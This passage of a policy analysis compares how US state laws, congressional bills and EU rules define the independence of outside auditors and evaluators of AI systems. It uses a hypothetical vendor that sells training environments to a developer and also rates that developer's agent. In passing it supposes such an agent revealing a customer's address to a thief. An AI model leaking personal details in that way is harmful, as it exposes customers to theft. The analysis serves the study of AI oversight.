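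SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how an assessor can become an independent verification organization (IVO). Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but they might want to, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The vendor's $300,000 fee would be allowed if other assessors charge about the same. The rule might also stop a vendor from selling ratings at a loss to attract buyers for its environments, as some accounting firms reportedly did with audits.

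The $4 million environment contract is harder to classify. The agency must consider whether an IVO has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The developer doesn't manage the vendor, and a large vendor could operate without the developer's business. A small vendor that gets 40% of its revenue from the developer might not survive losing that revenue, but most people would call that financial dependence, which this criterion doesn't mention.

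SB 813 has a separate criterion on managing conflicts of interest, which includes "ensuring financial relationships do not impact the judgment and decisionmaking of the IVO". The vendor could reply that its testers have their own managers and earn nothing from environment sales. The Indian rating agencies could have given a similar answer, but their consulting customers still got better ratings. SB 813 doesn't settle whether this kind of separation is enough. The law requires the agency to consider existing standards, so the agency could settle the question by adopting a numerical limit like the one for California's climate verifiers, or a ban on consultancy like the one in ISO/IEC 17065.

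SB 813 has no specific rule about assessors judging their own past work. IVOs must report funding changes that affect their independence, but they may redact trade secrets, and an IVO that sells to a developer could easily argue that those sales are a trade secret.

### California's ban on conflicted audits

AB 1405 gives a much clearer answer. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out what the law calls a covered AI audit. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids a registered auditor to do such an audit in either of these situations:

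- **Relationships:** The auditor has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count by itself.
- **Own work:** The auditor would have to evaluate something it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee".

The vendor would almost certainly fail on both counts, because its environment contract is worth 13 times its fee and it wrote the 500 tasks used to train the agent on what proof of identity to accept.

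Each ban also covers some cases that the other misses. If the vendor had sold the developer only 50 custom tasks for $10,000, the relationship might be too small for the ban on relationships to apply, but the ban on auditing one's own work has no minimum price. An off-the-shelf environment that ten developers license is arguably not something the vendor designed "for the auditee", but the ban on relationships would still apply if the license brought in enough money. A cheap license for such an environment might escape both bans.

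The ban on relationships covers one that the auditor "has", so a contract that ended last month might not count. The ban on evaluating one's own work has no time limit. This suits AI agents, because an agent can keep a habit it learned in training long after its developer has stopped paying for the training.

AB 1405 also bars individual auditors from discussing a job with a company while they are auditing it. If that rule had applied to METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the team member who was discussing a job there would have had to leave the team or end the talks. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but lawmakers dropped that provision. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

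The law's main weakness is that it covers only audits of controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law". If a privacy law required the developer to verify customers before revealing their details, the vendor couldn't audit those checks. But it could still publish a general safety rating that graded the same agent "Very Good" at protecting personal details. The law also wouldn't cover public rankings like those of Mercor and Surge AI.

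IVOs that carry out covered audits will also have to register under AB 1405. The vendor might therefore become an IVO but still be unable to audit its own customers. It could then use the IVO title to advertise ratings that neither law restricts.

### Illinois and the meaning of "financial interest"

Illinois has the only American AI law that requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that this does not require them to undergo an audit.

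The audit rule in Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. These developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer has a plan for catastrophic risks and follows it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than an agent would cause by giving a thief a customer's address.

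The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party". This rule applies when the vendor's customer wants the vendor as its auditor, if the customer is large enough for the Act to cover. The developer may pay the auditor for its services, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result.

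The ban is easiest to apply to shareholdings. It covers only those between a developer and its own auditor. Meta couldn't hire Scale AI as its auditor, because Meta owns a large stake in the company. OpenAI could hire Goodfire even if Anthropic still owned part of Goodfire.

The act doesn't define "financial interest", and there are good arguments on both sides about whether a supply contract is one. A financial interest in a company usually means shares or debt. The accountants' code of ethics uses the term this way and treats business relationships separately. California's lawmakers also listed "financial" and "business" relationships side by side, which suggests they saw a difference. On this reading, selling to the developer doesn't give the vendor a financial interest in it.

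On the other hand, the Illinois bill states that a developer may pay its auditor, which would be unnecessary if only shares and debt counted as a financial interest. The law firm McDermott seems to read the clause more broadly. Its *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the rule as allowing no financial interest "other than payment for the service". On that reading, a $4 million contract for something else would be forbidden. But McDermott was only briefly summarizing the bill, and the bill's sentence about payment may exist mainly to introduce the ban on paying for results. Latham & Watkins repeats the rule without explaining what a financial interest is.

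The broader reading fits the law's purpose better. A vendor that owned $1,000 of the developer's shares would be ineligible on either reading, so it would be strange if one with $4 million of sales to protect were eligible. But a court that read the act literally could disagree. The state attorney general, who alone can enforce the act, could reduce the uncertainty by publishing an interpretation before 2028. Until then, a cautious developer would choose another auditor. Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty for failing to get the required audit at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

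Even the broader reading does not cover past work. If the environment contract expired in December, the vendor would have no remaining financial interest in January, and the act does not explicitly ban auditing one's own work. An opponent could argue that the audit must still be "independent" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which for accountants include independence. That argument might succeed, but AB 1405 makes it unnecessary.

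Readers of the audit report might not learn about the contract either. The report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and list those of the "personnel involved in the audit". The vendor holds the environment contract as a company, so it could argue that no individual has a conflict to list. The developer may also remove trade secrets before publishing the report, though it generally must explain what kind of information it removed and why. DLA Piper found no provision explicitly giving a state body the right to see the unredacted version.

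### Bills in Congress

On September 16, 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to regulate advanced AI. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups asked for audits to be "both mandatory and conducted independently", but they didn't define independence.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three major proposals that were before Congress in early December. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), while the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators.

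The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside review. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety plans. The same ban on financial interests would apply as in Illinois, so the question about supply contracts would become national. For the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, an IVO would also judge whether their plans and safeguards are good enough.

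An IVO would need a federal license. To grant one, a Commerce Department official would have to find that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The vendor gets about 90% of its revenue from that industry, so it couldn't plausibly meet this test, even if it sold nothing to the developer it wanted to assess.

This is the strictest wording in any of the American laws and bills discussed here. Read literally, it might also exclude a firm whose only income is fees from assessing AI developers. But elsewhere the bill requires only "adequate independence" and leaves the detailed rules on conflicts and funding to the department. Those rules would have to distinguish assessment fees from income from other sales.

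The July version would also punish IVOs for bad assessments, whereas a company that publishes an inaccurate ranking faces no similar penalty. The department would have to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended repairs that the developer failed to make adequately.

However, the threat of losing a license would work better on some firms than on others. Under the earlier assumptions, an honest bad rating costs the vendor an expected $2.15 million, and an inflated rating has a 10% chance of exposure, so honesty is the better business decision only if exposure would cost the vendor more than $21.5 million. If exposure would do $10 million of damage to the vendor's reputation, the license would have to be worth another $11.5 million, or about 38 ratings at $300,000 each. For a firm that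 sells only the rating, the damage to its reputation is already enough. A revocable license would therefore be useful alongside a ban on other sales, but it would be a poor replacement for the ban.

The bill itself may create a self-review problem. An IVO has to propose a procedure for "prescribing and assessing" repairs to the weaknesses it finds. If it prescribed a new identity check and the check didn't work, it would have to admit that its own advice was wrong. The department could limit this problem by having IVOs state what an agent must achieve and letting the developer decide how.

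Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, but according to Hashim and colleagues, it still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Under such a system, an independent verification organization with a conflict of interest could do more damage than one that only publishes ratings, because a lenient assessment might help a dangerous model reach the market. The definition of independence would therefore be one of the most important parts of the licensing system.

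The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. A developer couldn't replace these evaluators with more lenient ones, and they would have no training environments to sell. The vendor's conflict of interest could return if the government hired outside firms as evaluators, as the US AI Safety Institute did with Scale AI. Most of the proposal's measures would take effect after 18 months.

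### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a strict independence rule, but it applies to few assessments. Some high-risk AI systems need approval from a notified body, an organization that a national authority has designated to check them. Under Article 31, notified bodies, their top managers and their assessment staff may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do anything, specifically including consultancy, that could compromise their independence in the assessments they are responsible for.

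The ban on development work also covers work for companies that aren't the notified body's clients. A vendor that sold environments for training high-risk agents might argue, as it might under ISO/IEC 17065, that it only supplies material and isn't "directly" involved in development. That argument would be hard to sustain under the broader ban on conflicting activities, because the vendor's sales depend on the same developers whose systems it would judge.

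Ordinary AI customer-service agents usually aren't high-risk under the EU AI Act. Developers of many high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, may do the required assessment themselves. Assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body, is required mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

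Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most powerful models, the code calls for evaluations by outsiders who don't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. SB 813 uses similar language for independent verification organizations (IVOs) but leaves out financial dependence.

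Like Anthropic's rule on dependence, that word would probably disqualify the vendor with $10 million in revenue but not the one with $1 billion. It also doesn't address judging one's own work.

### Whether enough auditors exist

Critics of audit laws object that governments are requiring audits before anyone knows how to do them or who is qualified. In May 2026, the Republican leader of the Illinois Senate, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from becoming an auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that lawmakers then amended the bill to clarify who could do the audits and what they should cover. TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

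*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that the audits and risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law rely on methods "that do not yet exist". This is a serious problem for any law that requires an auditor to decide whether a model is safe, but it is less serious for the Illinois audit, which mainly checks whether a developer has done what it promised. An auditor can check whether a required test took place even if experts disagree about how much the test proves.

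There are probably enough auditors for the largest developers. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI each have six people. Ten teams of that size would take 60 of the few hundred people who Brundage and colleagues estimated were working for dedicated evaluation organizations in January. Strict rules would disqualify some of these people, and the rest have other work. But a ban on auditors that sell training would disqualify few, since most evaluation groups don't sell any. FRONTIER's requirement of independence from the whole industry could disqualify many more if regulators counted assessment fees or past jobs as conflicts. Certifying thousands of companies' agents would take far more people than auditing ten developers.

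Supporters of IVOs argue that private organizations can adapt faster than the government. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), written for a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, called them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". That may be true, but it doesn't explain where IVOs would find staff or how they would stay independent while competing for developers' business. Neither Illinois nor California set up a pooled fund to choose and pay assessors, so developers will still choose and pay their own.

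The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are more concerned about letting companies check themselves. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would avoid the commercial conflict of interest, but the government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, usually for less money.

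The delays in the state laws are a more practical answer to the shortage of auditors. Illinois developers have until 2028 to find auditors, and California's registration rule starts a year later. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, which would also give new auditors some practice. Under the EU's Code, a developer that searches early and still can't find a qualified independent evaluator may go ahead without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty. This is more honest than calling a conflicted assessor independent, though a developer might not search very hard.

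The table compares the rules that address an assessor's independence. The FRONTIER entry describes the July rules for licensing IVOs.

| Law or code | Applies to | Assessment fees | Other sales to the developer | Past work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Assessors that want the IVO title | Market rate, whatever the result | Must not affect judgment, with details left to the agency | No specific rule |
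| California AB 1405 | Auditors of controls needed to comply with state law | Reasonable pay allowed | Forbidden if likely to impair independence | Can't audit what they materially designed for the client |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors of the largest developers | Allowed, whatever the result | Forbidden if a sale is a "financial interest", which is unsettled | No specific rule |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | IVOs for the very largest developers | IVOs must report their funding and revenue | IVOs must be independent of the AI industry | Left to conflict-of-interest regulations |
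| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Notified bodies for high-risk systems | Developer pays | Forbidden if they could compromise independence, including consultancy | No direct involvement in developing high-risk systems |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators of the most powerful models | Allowed without financial dependence | Allowed without financial dependence | No specific rule |
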